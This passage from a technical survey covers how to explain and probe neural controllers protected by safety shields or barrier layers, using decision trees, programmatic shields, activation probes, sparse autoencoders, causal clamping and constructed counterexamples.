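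The trees reproduce the shield exactly, including any errors in its model. In the hardest highway task, a few crashes occurred during training even with the shield in place, because the model did not match the simulator perfectly. A tree built from the same model would have listed the actions that led to those crashes as allowed. The model must also have a finite number of states and actions, so engineers divide continuous quantities such as speed into steps, and this division is another source of error.

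Finally, the trees explain the network no better than a safety layer does. At 5 m, the shield allows the wall robot to brake or keep its speed, but it doesn't explain why the robot does one or the other.

It can even be unclear what the network would have done without the shield. Shields that replace a rejected choice leave a record of it, but others, including those in Rieder and colleagues' training runs, remove the blocked actions before the network chooses. Cano Córdoba's definition of interference suggests running the network again with all actions available. If it picks a blocked one, the shield changed its choice. But training gives the network no feedback on actions it could not take in that state, so its preference for one of them may mean little. Action aliasing creates the same problem for continuous actions.

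### Shields written as short programs

Another way to make a shield readable is to write it as a short program. Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, present a method called Aegis that produces shields of about six lines. For a simulated quadcopter with tilt angle η and angular velocity ω, the program first computes a fallback command:

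κ = −0.48η − 1.29ω

If the network's command differs from κ by more than 0.59, the shield executes κ. Otherwise, it leaves the command unchanged. For example, when η = 0.5 and ω = 0.2, κ is about −0.50, so the shield accepts a command of 0 but replaces 0.3 with −0.50. An earlier method, VRL, also switches to a linear fallback, but it uses a 15-term polynomial to decide when.

Anyone can check the Aegis rule by hand, but for every intervention it shows only that the command was too far from the fallback, not what the danger was. The size of the correction is also less informative than in a layer that makes the smallest possible change, because this shield's corrections are never smaller than 0.59.

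The guarantee is also incomplete, because Shi and colleagues verify only that the fallback alone keeps a linear approximation of the machine within its limits. They choose the switching threshold by simulation. On eight simulated systems, the networks alone broke a safety rule in an average of 79 out of 1,000 runs, and with Aegis they never did. With random thresholds the average was 117, higher than without any shield, so verifying the fallback does not make the combination safe.

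Aegis intervened an average of 313 times, compared with 473 for VRL, and a larger share of its interventions prevented a violation, though some were still unnecessary. With the shield, the machines took 23.6 steps to return to a steady state, up from 13.3 without it and close to the 25.1 steps they took with the fallback alone. Shi and colleagues designed these shields to save computing time and memory and did not test whether people found them easier to understand.

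### What happened when people used the explanations

User studies have tested *xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), a related method that has no formal guarantee. It trains two additional networks for each controller, one to estimate its future reward and the other its future safety violations. It also groups similar states and draws a graph of how the controller moves between the groups, with both estimates attached. If a separate safety network can override the controller, the graph shows whether the controller or the safety network chose each action.

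The risk estimate predicts what will happen if the controller continues as trained, while a shield's risk estimate assumes the safest actions from then on. It also has to be trained on recorded violations, so it could be zero everywhere for a controller that never broke its rule.

Shefin and colleagues showed 270 people videos of a simulated agent that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles while an attacker interfered with its actions. Each person received the estimates, the graph or both, and then had to say what the agent would do in a high-risk state, why, and whether it would succeed.

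| Explanation | Correct answers, agent with a safety method | Correct answers, agent without one |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates alone | 68.9% | 48.1% |
| Graph alone | 73.7% | 60.4% |
| Both (xSRL) | 77.4% | 60.4% |

The graph seems to have helped more than the estimates. Adding the estimates to the graph raised the score by less than four points for agents with a safety method and not at all for the others. The 73.7% figure is uncertain because the paper's separate results for the three safety methods average 64.5%. Every group received some explanation, so the study did not measure how much people would have understood from the videos alone.

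Participants also had to pick the safer of two agents, one with a safety method and one without. For one safety method, 83% chose correctly with the graph alone, 70% with both explanations and 40% with the estimates alone, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. For the other two methods, 90% and 83% chose correctly with both explanations, close to the results with the graph alone.

An explanation can help people answer such questions even if it describes the controller inaccurately. Shefin and colleagues found that the graphs predicted 63% of the actions of an agent that was not under attack, but only 32% to 34% of the actions of the three agents with safety methods. Rieder and colleagues' trees match their shield in every state, but nobody has yet measured how well people can use them.

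## What can be read from the network's activations without examples of violations?

We can explain a correction by examining the safety layer or shield that made it, but to explain what the network proposed, we have to examine the network's activations. If the controller is always safe, a two-class probe can't learn to distinguish safe from unsafe behavior, but probes can still learn to estimate quantities that vary during safe behavior. For example, the wall robot obeys its rule both 2 m and 10 m from the margin, and a probe can learn to estimate that distance.

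### Probes for a continuous quantity

The simplest such probe is a linear regression. For each recorded step j, the researcher needs the activations zⱼ and the clearance hⱼ. Least squares then finds the weights w and the constant c that minimise

Σ (w·zⱼ + c − hⱼ)²

The sum estimates clearance instead of assigning classes, so it can be fitted without examples of violations. The usual measure of fit is R², which is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for estimates no better than always giving the average clearance. The researcher should compute it on runs that were not used for fitting.

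*Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology* (Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller, 2018) calls w a regression concept vector because it points in the direction in which the quantity increases. The network it studies classifies microscope images of breast tissue as tumour or non-tumour. This network is not a controller and has no safety guarantee, but the method needs only activations and a measured quantity, such as the average area of the cell nuclei in an image.

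A good fit shows that the activations contain the quantity, but not that the network uses it. To measure use, Graziani and colleagues compute a sensitivity score:

S(x) = ∇f(z(x))·w

Here f is the network's output as a function of the activations. The score is positive if the output rises when the activations move towards larger values of the quantity, negative if it falls, and zero if it stays the same.

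For a controller, f should be the proposed action. Suppose the wall robot's recordings vary in both clearance and requested speed. Its activations are (h, r), so the fit gives w = (1, 0) with an R² of 1. The network always proposes r, so the gradient of the proposal is (0, 1) and the sensitivity is 0. The clearance is in the activations but doesn't affect what the network proposes.

A probe and a sensitivity score together can help explain why a network fails without its safety layer, as one of Yang and colleagues' networks often did. If a probe can read the distance to the obstacles but the sensitivity is near zero, the network encodes the distance but relies on the safety layer to avoid them. If no probe can read the distance, the network may never have encoded it.

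A single sensitivity score may reflect an unusual input or a poor fit. Graziani and colleagues therefore multiply R² by the average sensitivity over many inputs and divide by the standard deviation of those sensitivities. The result is small if the fit is poor or if the sensitivity often changes sign between inputs. For one shape measure, R² varied widely between repeated fits and averaged about zero, so the vector was probably a random direction. The combined score correctly showed no effect (p = 1.0), whereas a simpler score, the share of images with positive sensitivity, gave p = 0.01.

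### What to probe for

A safe controller's recordings contain targets other than clearance, the obvious one. The table gives their values for the wall robot at 2 m when its network proposes 3 m/s.

| Target | Value in the example | Does it need a separate proposed action? |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance h | 2 m | No |
| Time to reach the margin | 0.67 s at the proposed speed, 2 s at the executed speed | Only for the proposed speed |
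| Size of the correction | 2 m/s | Yes |
| Whether a constraint binds | Yes | No |

The time to reach the margin is infinite when the robot stands still, so it's easier to probe for its inverse, speed divided by clearance. The layer keeps the executed speed at or below 0.5h, so the ratio computed from it is exactly 0.5 on every corrected step, where a probe has no variation to learn from. The ratio computed from the proposed speed isn't capped and is 1.5 in the example.

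The size of the correction is zero on every uncorrected step, so a straight line fits it badly. A better target is the shortfall from the first section, b − aᵀu₀, which for the wall robot is the proposed speed minus 0.5h. It is positive when the proposal breaks the limit and negative when the proposal is well within it, so a controller whose executed actions are always safe can still produce both positive and negative values. But the last layers of any network compute the proposal, so their activations contain it. A probe for the shortfall is therefore informative only if it predicts the shortfall better than a probe given the proposal alone.

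Whether a constraint binds is a yes-or-no property, and a safe controller normally has examples of both answers. An ordinary logistic probe therefore works.

### Three ways a clearance probe can mislead

The quantity may be readable from the raw input. If a distance sensor feeds the wall robot's network, a probe on the sensor reading alone will have an R² of 1. The control is to fit the same probe to the raw input and report how much the activations add.

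Another control is to probe an untrained copy of the network. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) did this for π0.5, a policy without a safety guarantee that controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. It scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the part of the network that outputs movements, probes for facts such as whether the hand held an object had a median AUROC of at least 0.997 with training and 0.51 without it. In the part that processes the images and text, the probes reached 0.998 with training and 0.87 without it, so most of their performance there does not come from training.

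The recordings also contain only clearances of zero or more. Suppose one network has an activation equal to h and another has one equal to the larger of h and zero. The two activations are identical on every recorded step, and both give a perfect probe. If a gust pushed the robot 1 m past the margin, the first activation would be −1 and the second 0. A researcher can partly test for this by fitting the probe on clearances above 2 m and checking how well it extrapolates to smaller ones. Testing it beyond the boundary requires constructed inputs, which the next section covers.

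The third problem is that the safety layer makes speed depend on clearance. On corrected steps the robot's speed is exactly 0.5h, so each can be calculated from the other. Suppose a network receives the robot's current speed but no measurement of its clearance. Clearance can still be estimated from that speed. In the four recorded steps, the robot drives at 1, 2, 3 and 3 m/s at clearances of 2, 4, 8 and 10 m, and the best linear estimate of clearance from speed has an R² of 0.91.

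To check whether a clearance probe is really reading speed, the researcher can test it on steps where clearance and speed don't follow their usual relationship. At 2 m with a requested speed of 0.5 m/s, the speed-based estimate of the clearance is −0.4 m. At 10 m with a request of 1 m/s, it is 1.5 m. Recordings from normal operation may contain few such steps, so the researcher may have to vary the requests deliberately. The same test can show whether a speed probe is really reading clearance.

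A probe can also fail when the activations do contain the information. *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (Li and Shen, 2026), a study of language models, separates three causes of failure: the features lack the information, the permitted rules are too simple to extract it, or the fitting went wrong. For the wall robot, a linear probe may miss a clearance that the network encodes along a curve. A more flexible probe can find it, but is also more likely to compute the answer itself from the raw input.

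### What driving networks encode about other cars

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study to compare probes on raw inputs with probes on activations. None of its networks had a safety guarantee. One learned by imitating recorded human drivers and another by reinforcement learning in a simulator. A third predicted the paths of several vehicles at once. Jeon and colleagues trained the imitation network on 100 to 80,000 traffic scenes and the reinforcement-learning network on up to 10,000.

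They divided the area around the car into 64 squares, each 12.5 m wide, and trained linear probes to predict which square another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. They scored the probes by macro F1, which combines missed and false detections in each square and averages over the squares, so rarely occupied squares count as much as frequently occupied ones. A perfect score is 1. The table gives the gain over a probe on the raw input, along with how often the car hit another vehicle in unseen scenes.

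| Network | Training scenes | Gain, 1 s ahead | Gain, 4 s ahead | Vehicle collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 100 | 0.020 | 0.012 | 18.3% |
| Imitation | 10,000 | 0.070 | 0.019 | 7.3% |
| Imitation | 80,000 | 0.061 | 0.016 | 7.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 100 | 0.049 | 0.057 | 9.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,000 | 0.073 | 0.068 | 6.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 10,000 | 0.056 | −0.008 | 2.3% |

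The imitation network's gain and its safety improved together up to 10,000 scenes and then levelled off. But the reinforcement-learning network had by far its fewest collisions after 10,000 scenes, when a probe on its activations predicted the other vehicle's position four seconds ahead slightly worse than a probe on the raw input. Jeon and colleagues suggest that this network increasingly concentrates on the near future. A network can become safer while the information about other cars in its activations becomes harder to read, so probe scores are a poor substitute for measuring safety.

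The gains are also small in absolute terms. Probes on the imitation network had an F1 below 0.1 for other vehicles, compared with more than 0.5 for the car's own future position. Information about other vehicles was slightly easier to read in early layers than in late ones. The car's own position one second ahead was easier to read in late layers once the network had trained on at least 5,000 scenes. One would expect this pattern if the network gradually converts information about traffic into a plan. The reinforcement-learning network merges its information about other vehicles early, so Jeon and colleagues had no late layer to probe for those vehicles.

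With more training data, the imitation and reinforcement-learning networks encoded distant vehicles less and nearby ones more. But they did not clearly encode nearby vehicles that were approaching more than those that were moving away. A clearance probe alone would have missed this, because an approaching car and a receding one can be equally close. Detecting the difference requires a probe for a quantity such as time to contact.

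Jeon and colleagues also examined the seconds before collisions. In the imitation network, the probe's signal for the area right around the car became strong only in the last second, which they consider too late to avoid a crash. The reinforcement-learning network showed a similar pattern, but there were few collisions to analyse. All of these episodes ended in a collision, however, so they may be the ones in which the network reacted late. A fair comparison would include near misses. In a controller with a safety layer, a researcher could examine the steps before large corrections instead of collisions, and compare them with steps on which the network slowed down by itself.

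### Are the network's outputs enough?

A network's outputs are easier to read than its activations, and they might show that the network is unsure before a collision. *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) tested this on six published navigation agents that follow written directions, such as "go downstairs and stop by the kitchen table", through simulated buildings. The agents had no safety guarantee. When the simulator let agents slide along obstacles, between 38.5% and 56.8% of the runs that reached their goal included contact with a wall or furniture.

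Pham and colleagues then turned sliding off and tried to predict whether an agent would collide within its next three actions. They computed three signals from each agent's outputs: how evenly it spread its scores over the available choices, how far the best choice led the second best, and how likely it was to stop. The AUROC of these signals ranged from 0.301 to 0.673. A value below 0.5 means the signal was related to collisions in the opposite direction from the one assumed. The direction differed between agents, so no single rule would work for all of them.

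Simple calculations outside the network did much better. On the main set of routes, the free space ahead, computed from depth cameras, had an AUROC of 0.759 to 0.832. A record of where the agent had already got stuck reached 0.862 to 0.981, but it can only predict repeated collisions at the same spot. For first contacts, the depth calculation scored 0.714 to 0.851, compared with 0.478 to 0.645 for the agents' outputs.

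Pham and colleagues did not probe the agents' activations, and they point out that these might still encode the risk. Their result is a useful baseline for anyone who does probe them, because a probe that predicts danger less well than a depth camera has little value as a warning. A controller with a barrier layer already computes h at every step, so it doesn't need a probe to detect danger, and the reason to probe it is to find out what information its network encodes.

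### Finding features without choosing them first

A regression probe can find only quantities that a researcher has thought to measure. A sparse autoencoder starts from the activations instead and learns a dictionary of directions, usually called features. It approximates each activation vector x as

x ≈ b + α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + …

where b is a constant vector, each uᵢ is a learned direction of length 1, and each αᵢ is zero or more. Training minimises the squared error of this approximation plus λ times the sum of all the αᵢ. (This λ sets the strength of the penalty and is not a multiplier.) The penalty encourages the autoencoder to explain each vector with few features. Suppose x = (1.2, 1.6) and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Using the first two directions costs a penalty of 2.8λ, while using twice the third gives the same x for 2λ.

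Ahmed and colleagues use such dictionaries in a method called MIND. They tested it on three policies that control robot arms from camera images and written instructions, none with a safety guarantee. For the policy OpenVLA, they recorded 4,096 activations at one layer and learned a dictionary of 16,384 features from three to four million activation vectors for each group of tasks. Roughly 40 to 50 features were active at a time. They fitted the dictionary without labels and without regard to whether a run had succeeded.

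The features then need names. In earlier work, a person would look at the moments when a feature was most active and describe what they had in common. MIND instead starts from a fixed list of concepts, some about the present, such as "bowl grasped", and some about the next action, such as "gripper closing next". A feature gets a concept's name if the feature has been active at least 50 times, the concept is true at least 90% of those times, and the feature is active in at least 5% of the cases where the concept is true.

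Ahmed and colleagues then applied the same thresholds to held-out runs. When the robot started from new positions, 15 to 31 OpenVLA features per group of tasks still met the thresholds for an action name, and 13 to 28 met them for a state name. Individual activations, random directions and a dictionary from an untrained copy of the network yielded no names that passed. On π0.5 in simulation, the dictionaries covered 42 to 53 concepts per task, compared with 13 to 16 for individual activations.

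A feature can pass the test for its name while being inactive in 95% of the cases where its concept is true. When the "bowl grasped" feature is inactive, the network may therefore still represent the grasp in another way. On the physical robot, linear probes could read every concept on the list, with a median AUROC above 0.99, even though the dictionary had no named feature for many of them.

This naming procedure doesn't require any violations. For a controller with a safety layer, the list could include "constraint binds", "clearance below 2 m" and "proposal above the limit", all of which occur in normal operation. However, Ahmed and colleagues learned their dictionaries from runs that included failed attempts. The method didn't require the failed attempts to be labeled, but features for unusual situations may have come from them, and a dictionary learned only from successful runs might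 lack those features.

MIND's other half is an alarm, which does need examples of failures because it is trained on runs labelled as successful or failed. It is a logistic model whose inputs are how long and how often each named feature has been active. On π0.5 in simulation, it caught 99% of failures and gave false alarms in 3% of successful runs. A similar alarm that used all the activations caught 95%, with false alarms in 6%. On the physical robot, where there were at most 14 failures per task to learn from, neither alarm was clearly better than chance.

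These were failures to complete a task, such as not grasping a bowl, and a controller with a safety guarantee can still have many of them. For example, the drone in Findeisen and colleagues' maze came to rest at a bend. The same kind of alarm could therefore learn to predict stalls, but not violations that never happen. Explaining the failures was harder than detecting them. MIND passes its record of named features to a language model, which writes a short diagnosis. On OpenVLA, the diagnosis gave the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases.

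### Are the features general, and do they help?

Earlier research on sparse autoencoders in robot policies was less encouraging. Ahmed and colleagues report that Swann and colleagues (2026) concluded that most features are memorised, meaning they respond to a few particular runs or scenes. At most one feature in ten was general, and on OpenVLA fewer than one in 200. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the earlier method, which averaged all the activations from a camera frame into one vector before training the autoencoder and relied on people to name the features.

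Their own results are consistent with that proportion, though. At most 59 of OpenVLA's 16,384 features kept a name in any group of tasks, which is also fewer than one in 200. Some of the unnamed features may be general and represent something that was not on the list of concepts, so the true proportion is unknown. There is good evidence that a few dozen features are general, but an investigator should not expect a randomly chosen feature to be one of them.

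A dictionary can also reproduce the activations almost perfectly and still lose information the controller uses. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) replaced the activations of running policies, which also lacked safety guarantees, with their dictionary's approximation. At one of OpenVLA's middle layers, the approximation captured 99.9% of the variation, but the policy's success rate fell from 68% to zero. OpenVLA chooses each part of a movement from 256 discrete steps, and small errors may have changed its choices and then accumulated. The robot typically ended up almost still, so the camera image stopped changing and the policy kept repeating the same action. On π0.5, which outputs continuous movements, success stayed above 95%.

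In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on 113 classification tasks for language models. For each task, they chose the probe that did best on validation data and measured its accuracy on new data. Adding probes built on sparse autoencoder features to the candidates did not consistently improve accuracy, whether the training examples were plentiful, scarce, mislabelled or very unevenly divided between the two classes. When the test data differed in style or language from the training data, an ordinary logistic probe usually did better than one built on sparse autoencoder features.

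A researcher who already has labels for a quantity such as clearance thus has little reason to prefer a sparse autoencoder to a linear probe. A sparse autoencoder may help find quantities nobody thought to label, but Kantamneni and colleagues' comparison of probes did not test this. Relying on only a few features can also make decisions worse. Li and Shen restricted a system that chooses between helping, refusing and asking for clarification to two on/off features of one language model. Even the best possible rule for using them had an average loss 0.03 to 0.12 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than a rule with full information.

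### Describing single neurons with decision trees

In a small network, an investigator can take a more direct approach and describe every neuron. Wang, Xiao and colleagues did this for networks without a safety guarantee in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation* (2023). They trained a decision tree for each neuron to predict its activity from the state of the machine. Each branch of the tree combines a few conditions, such as "the pendulum is nearly upright and turning clockwise", to describe a situation in which the neuron behaves in a particular way. The method needs no labels or examples of failures.

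They then measured disentanglement, which is high when each neuron corresponds to one situation and each situation to one neuron. One measure is the variance of a neuron's activity within a branch, which should be low. Another, the mutual information gap, is the difference between how informative the best-matching neuron and the second-best are about a situation. If the two are equally informative, the gap is zero. A third, modularity, measures whether each neuron is informative about only one situation. Different branches can describe overlapping situations, so Wang and colleagues corrected the last two measures for the overlap.

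The table gives the mutual information gap for six kinds of network on three simulated tasks. Neural circuit policies are small networks whose sparse wiring follows a biological model.

| Task | Neural circuit policy | Range of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 0.365 | 0.230 to 0.306 |
| Running on two legs | 0.216 | 0.145 to 0.188 |
| Keeping a car in its lane from camera images | 0.390 | 0.135 to 0.195 |

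On the first two tasks, the neural circuit policies also had the shortest descriptions. On the running task, a neuron's tree in these policies had about four branches, compared with almost six in the other networks. Of the measures, the mutual information gap agreed most consistently with description length across all the networks. Wang and colleagues relied on an earlier user study that linked shorter descriptions to faster answers, and did not test these trees on people.

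In the running robot, one neuron was most active when a foot touched down too early and the robot was about to trip or flip forward. Wang and colleagues suggest monitoring such neurons to detect failures. Finding this neuron with the tree required no label for "tripping", but the robot did have to enter the dangerous positions for the neuron to respond to them. In a controller with a guarantee, a tree could similarly identify a neuron that becomes active as the machine approaches the boundary. It could not show what the neuron does beyond the boundary, and it could describe a clearance neuron in terms of speed, because the two are correlated on corrected steps. The tree also depends on which state variables the investigator provides, and it uses data from only one moment at a time.

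### Does the network use what a probe can read?

A quantity that can be read from the activations may have no influence on the output. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) studied six sizes of language model at eight stages of training. Linear probes could read the chosen property almost perfectly from the earliest stage tested. But in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and stage, shifting the activations along the probe's direction changed the answer no more than shifting them the same distance in random directions.

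The basic causal test is the same for a controller. Researchers change the activations along the direction in question, then by an equal amount along random directions, and compare the effects on the action. Ahmed and colleagues did this by clamping, which here means holding a feature at 1.5 times its maximum while the simulated robot runs. In OpenVLA, they clamped features for 14 concepts, such as "move up". For 12 of them, the share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. Clamping other features at the same multiple, or pushing along random directions, raised the share by at most eight percentage points. A direction fitted with labels worked about as well as the concept features, with shares of 95% to 100%.

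On π0.5, clamping had the opposite effect. Clamping the feature that was active when the arm was about to move forward along one axis reduced the share of such movements from 36% to 6%, compared with 48% when random features were clamped. The feature's name correctly described the movement it predicted, but the direction that best predicted a movement was not the direction that caused it. Probes trained with labels had the same problem. A regression concept vector would have revealed the reversal in advance as a negative sensitivity score, because Ahmed and colleagues found that the gradient of the action pointed away from all the predictive directions they tested.

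Jeon and colleagues changed what their driving networks encoded about another vehicle by adding the probe's direction for a chosen square to the early activations for that vehicle. They then used a second probe on a later layer to see whether the car's planned path had changed. It changed as intended in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation network and 37 of 58 for the reinforcement-learning network. This suggests that the networks use the information, but the counts have no baseline because the researchers showed the effect of random changes for only a few examples. They also did not check whether the car drove differently.

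A safety layer adds a difficulty that none of these experiments had. Suppose the wall robot has a different network, which does use the clearance and proposes a speed of 0.8h. The robot is 2 m from the margin, so the layer allows at most 1 m/s. A researcher changes the activation that encodes the clearance, but the layer still uses the true value from the sensor.

| Clearance according to the activation | Proposed speed | Executed speed |
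|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.8 m/s | 0.8 m/s |
| 2 m (true value) | 1.6 m/s | 1 m/s |
| 4 m | 3.2 m/s | 1 m/s |

Doubling the activation doubles the proposed speed but leaves the executed speed unchanged. Halving it reduces the proposed speed by 0.8 m/s but the executed speed by only 0.2 m/s. A researcher who recorded only the executed speed would conclude that the network hardly uses the clearance, or that it responds only to smaller values. The sensitivity score has the same problem when computed from the executed speed, because a binding constraint cancels the network's gradient along the constraint's direction. The score correctly shows an effect on every step when computed from the proposed speed.

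The error is largest near the boundary, where the layer intervenes most and where safety researchers will look first. Researchers can correct this by scoring causal tests on the proposed action and also recording the executed action. It is best to measure the first step after the change, from the same starting state, because later proposals also depend on where the executed actions have taken the machine.

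The layer enforces its rule whatever the network proposes, so if its assumptions hold, a researcher can also clamp features on a real machine without breaking that rule. Ahmed and colleagues clamped features only in simulation and plan to try it on a physical robot. If a controller's guarantee instead comes from its weights or from a proof, it covers only the unmodified network, so clamping should be tested in a simulator. The output of such a controller is the executed action, so the effect of clamping is directly visible.

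None of these studies probed a controller with a safety guarantee, and their results may not carry over. The driving networks had to learn about other cars to avoid collisions, while a network that trains behind a safety layer may get no reward for learning about obstacles. Yang and colleagues' robots would be a good first test. Of the two networks that trained behind the layer, only the one with the extra safety reward still did well when the layer was removed. If a probe found the obstacles in both networks' activations, the networks should differ in how sensitive their proposed actions are to those obstacles.

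## How can counterexamples be made when none occur?

Recordings of a safe controller stop at the boundary of the safe set, so a probe trained on them cannot learn what happens beyond it. To study how the network behaves there, or what differs inside the network when it proposes an action that would break the rule, researchers have to construct the missing cases. The execution trees that explain a shield contain such synthetic counterexamples, but they require a finite-state model. The table lists four constructions that do not require such a model.

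| What the researcher changes | What to record | Question it answers | Does it need a separate proposed action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome: a model predicts what a rejected proposal would have done | Proposed action, predicted outcome, activations | When does the network propose a violation, and what is different inside it then? | Yes |
| The safety rule | Executed actions and later states, from the same starting state | What difference does the rule make? | Yes |
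| The network's input or activations | The nearest case in which the action changes | What would have to be different for the controller to act otherwise? | No |
| An assumption behind the guarantee | States outside the safe set, and the activations in them | What does safety depend on? | No |

### Violations that the network only proposed

Suppose the wall robot is 0.2 m from the margin and its network proposes 3 m/s. The layer allows 0.1 m/s, so in a step of 0.1 s the robot moves 1 cm. At 3 m/s it would have moved 30 cm, ending 10 cm past the margin. The log of executed actions contains no violation, but anyone with a model of the robot can calculate the violation that the layer prevented.

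Sun, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learn With Imagination*, call these violations imaginary and use them to train networks. In terms of the barrier function h, their measure is

imaginary cost = h(after the executed action) − h(after the proposed action).

(Their own safety function has the opposite sign.) In the example the cost is 0.19 − (−0.1) = 0.29 m.

The imaginary cost differs from the size of the correction. Over a short step of length Δt, the imaginary cost is about Δt × aᵀ(u − u₀). On a corrected step aᵀu = b, so the cost is about Δt × (b − aᵀu₀), the shortfall times Δt. The size of the correction is the shortfall divided by ‖a‖. If the shortfall is 0.2 in two states, but ‖a‖ is 1 in one and 0.1 in the other, the imaginary cost is the same in both while the corrections are 0.2 and 2. A correction can therefore be large just because the action has little influence on safety in that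 state.

Sun and colleagues' training method, S-3PO, keeps a safety layer on during training and requires the largest imaginary cost in each run to fall to zero. They tested it on simulated robots that had to reach goals among hazards or pillars, including a wheeled robot, a three-link swimmer and a four-legged "ant". Over about six million training steps per task, the layer prevented every violation in the four tasks they present as representative. After each round of training, they also ran the network for 10,000 steps without the layer, and the cost of violations fell close to zero. The network needed less and less correction from the layer as training went on, whereas a network trained behind the same layer without the imaginary cost continued to need it. On a task with four hazards, training on the imaginary cost led to fewer violations than training on the size of the correction, as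 expected if correction size is the poorer measure of danger.

The guarantee during training assumes an exact model, time steps close to zero and no more than one critical obstacle at a time. Sun and colleagues also prove that a run with the layer on has no imaginary cost exactly when a run from the same starting state with the layer off has no violations. The proof requires a layer that intervenes only when the next state would leave the protected set, so it fails for a more cautious layer, such as the wall robot's. The robot that always proposed 0.55h was corrected at every step, even though it would never have crossed the margin with the layer off.

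For the same reason, a positive imaginary cost doesn't always mean that the layer prevented a violation. At 2 m, a proposal of 3 m/s has an imaginary cost of 1.9 − 1.7 = 0.2 m, but the robot would still have been 1.7 m from the margin. Researchers should record both the imaginary cost and the predicted barrier value after the proposal, and count a violation only when the barrier value is negative.

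Successful training leaves few or no imaginary violations to study. Records from early in training don't solve this, because the network had different weights then and its activations meant something different. It is better to put the finished network in harder situations, such as those with more obstacles or higher requested speeds, and record what it proposes there.

### Turning the records into matched pairs

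With enough rejected proposals, a researcher can use the contrastive methods that failed on executed actions. But a plain difference of means would mainly measure distance from the wall, as it would with corrected steps.

Matching removes this problem. For each proposal over the limit, the researcher looks for one within the limit at nearly the same clearance, then averages the differences between the two proposals across all pairs. Suppose the wall robot's activations are again its clearance and the requested speed, (h, r). Suppose also that its recordings contain these three pairs and two uncorrected steps at 3 m/s, one at a clearance of 8 m and one at 10 m.

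| Over the limit | Within the limit | Difference in activations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s at 1 m | 0.4 m/s at 1.1 m | (−0.1, 1.6) |
| 3 m/s at 2 m | 0.5 m/s at 2.1 m | (−0.1, 2.5) |
| 3 m/s at 4 m | 1 m/s at 3.9 m | (0.1, 2.0) |

Without matching, the difference between the two group means is (−2.69, 1.09), which points mostly along clearance. The average difference over the matched pairs is (−0.03, 2.03), so matching almost removes the effect of clearance. To study clearance, the researcher would match on requested speed instead.

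The matched direction could still encode only speed. A useful control is a pair in which both proposals are acceptable, such as 3 m/s and 1 m/s at 8 m. Their difference is (0, 2), so the direction separates these two harmless proposals about as well as it separates a violation from a safe action. This network's activations encode speed, but nothing in them specifically marks a proposal as over the limit. An activation equal to max(0, r − 0.5h) would differ within each matched pair but not within the control pair.

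### Loosening or replacing the rule

A researcher can also keep the network and change the layer. Suppose the wall robot's rule becomes v ≤ 1.5h. At 2 m the limit rises from 1 to 3 m/s, so the layer now allows the proposed 3 m/s. But the network runs before the layer, so its activations at that step are (2, 3) under either rule.

Changing the rule changes the activations only once the robot reaches a different state. After 0.1 s the robot is at 1.9 m under the old rule and 1.7 m under the new one, so the activations are (1.9, 3) and (1.7, 3). This difference encodes that the robot is closer to the wall under the new rule. Comparing the two runs therefore shows how the rule affects the robot's motion and how the network responds to the new situation, but not how the network represents the rule. ConstraintNet is an exception because it receives the allowed region as an input, so changing the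 region can change its activations at once.

Loosening this rule doesn't produce a collision either. A robot that obeys v ≤ 1.5h approaches the margin faster, but its clearance still shrinks towards zero without reaching it. To get a violation, the researcher has to move the margin. If the layer places it half a metre too close to the wall, the limit becomes 0.5(h + 0.5). A robot that starts at h = 2 m and drives at this limit crosses the true margin after 3.2 seconds. Unlike normal recordings, such a run can show whether an activation that tracks clearance keeps falling past the margin or stays at zero.

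Replacing a rule usually means designing or training a new layer. In *AnySafe*, Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) built a layer whose rule can change while the robot runs. The user supplies a picture of the outcome to avoid. A world model then forecasts the result of what the robot is about to do. This network compresses camera images into a list of numbers and predicts how actions will change those numbers. A fallback policy takes over if the action is forecast to leave the robot unable to avoid an outcome that closely matches the picture.

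A person remotely controlled a physical robot arm to sweep pieces of chocolate across a table, and the picture showed chocolate in the area to keep clear. Agrawal and colleagues compared their layer with three others, each trained to protect one fixed area. When the picture showed a spot between two of these areas, only their layer detected the danger.

They can also loosen the rule without retraining by changing how similar a situation must be to the picture before it counts as a failure. When a simulated car had to stay at least 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 m from a chosen point, its closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 m, respectively.

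Agrawal and colleagues recorded sequences of commands that swept objects close to a forbidden area and replayed them with their layer on. They did not use the layer for interpretability, but a researcher could replay a single sequence with several different pictures, so that the same command breaks one rule and satisfies another. The layer receives the picture as input, so its activations change with the rule, which could help explain how a learned layer works. The replays would not explain the commands, because the source of the commands never receives the picture.

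This layer has no formal guarantee. In 250 simulated runs starting from states in which the car could still avoid a failure, the fallback policy succeeded 92.4% of the time, about as often as a comparable layer with one fixed rule (90.8%). The method also assumes that the picture resembles the images the world model was trained on, so it can't yet handle a completely new kind of failure.

### Searching for the input that changes the action

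The constructions so far start from situations the controller has encountered. Another approach is to search for the smallest change to a situation that would change the controller's action. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) computes this change exactly for controllers with discrete inputs and actions. Starting from the actual state, the program changes one variable by one unit at a time and checks the controller's action. It keeps expanding the region in which the action stays the same, and the nearest states outside that region are the minimal counterfactuals.

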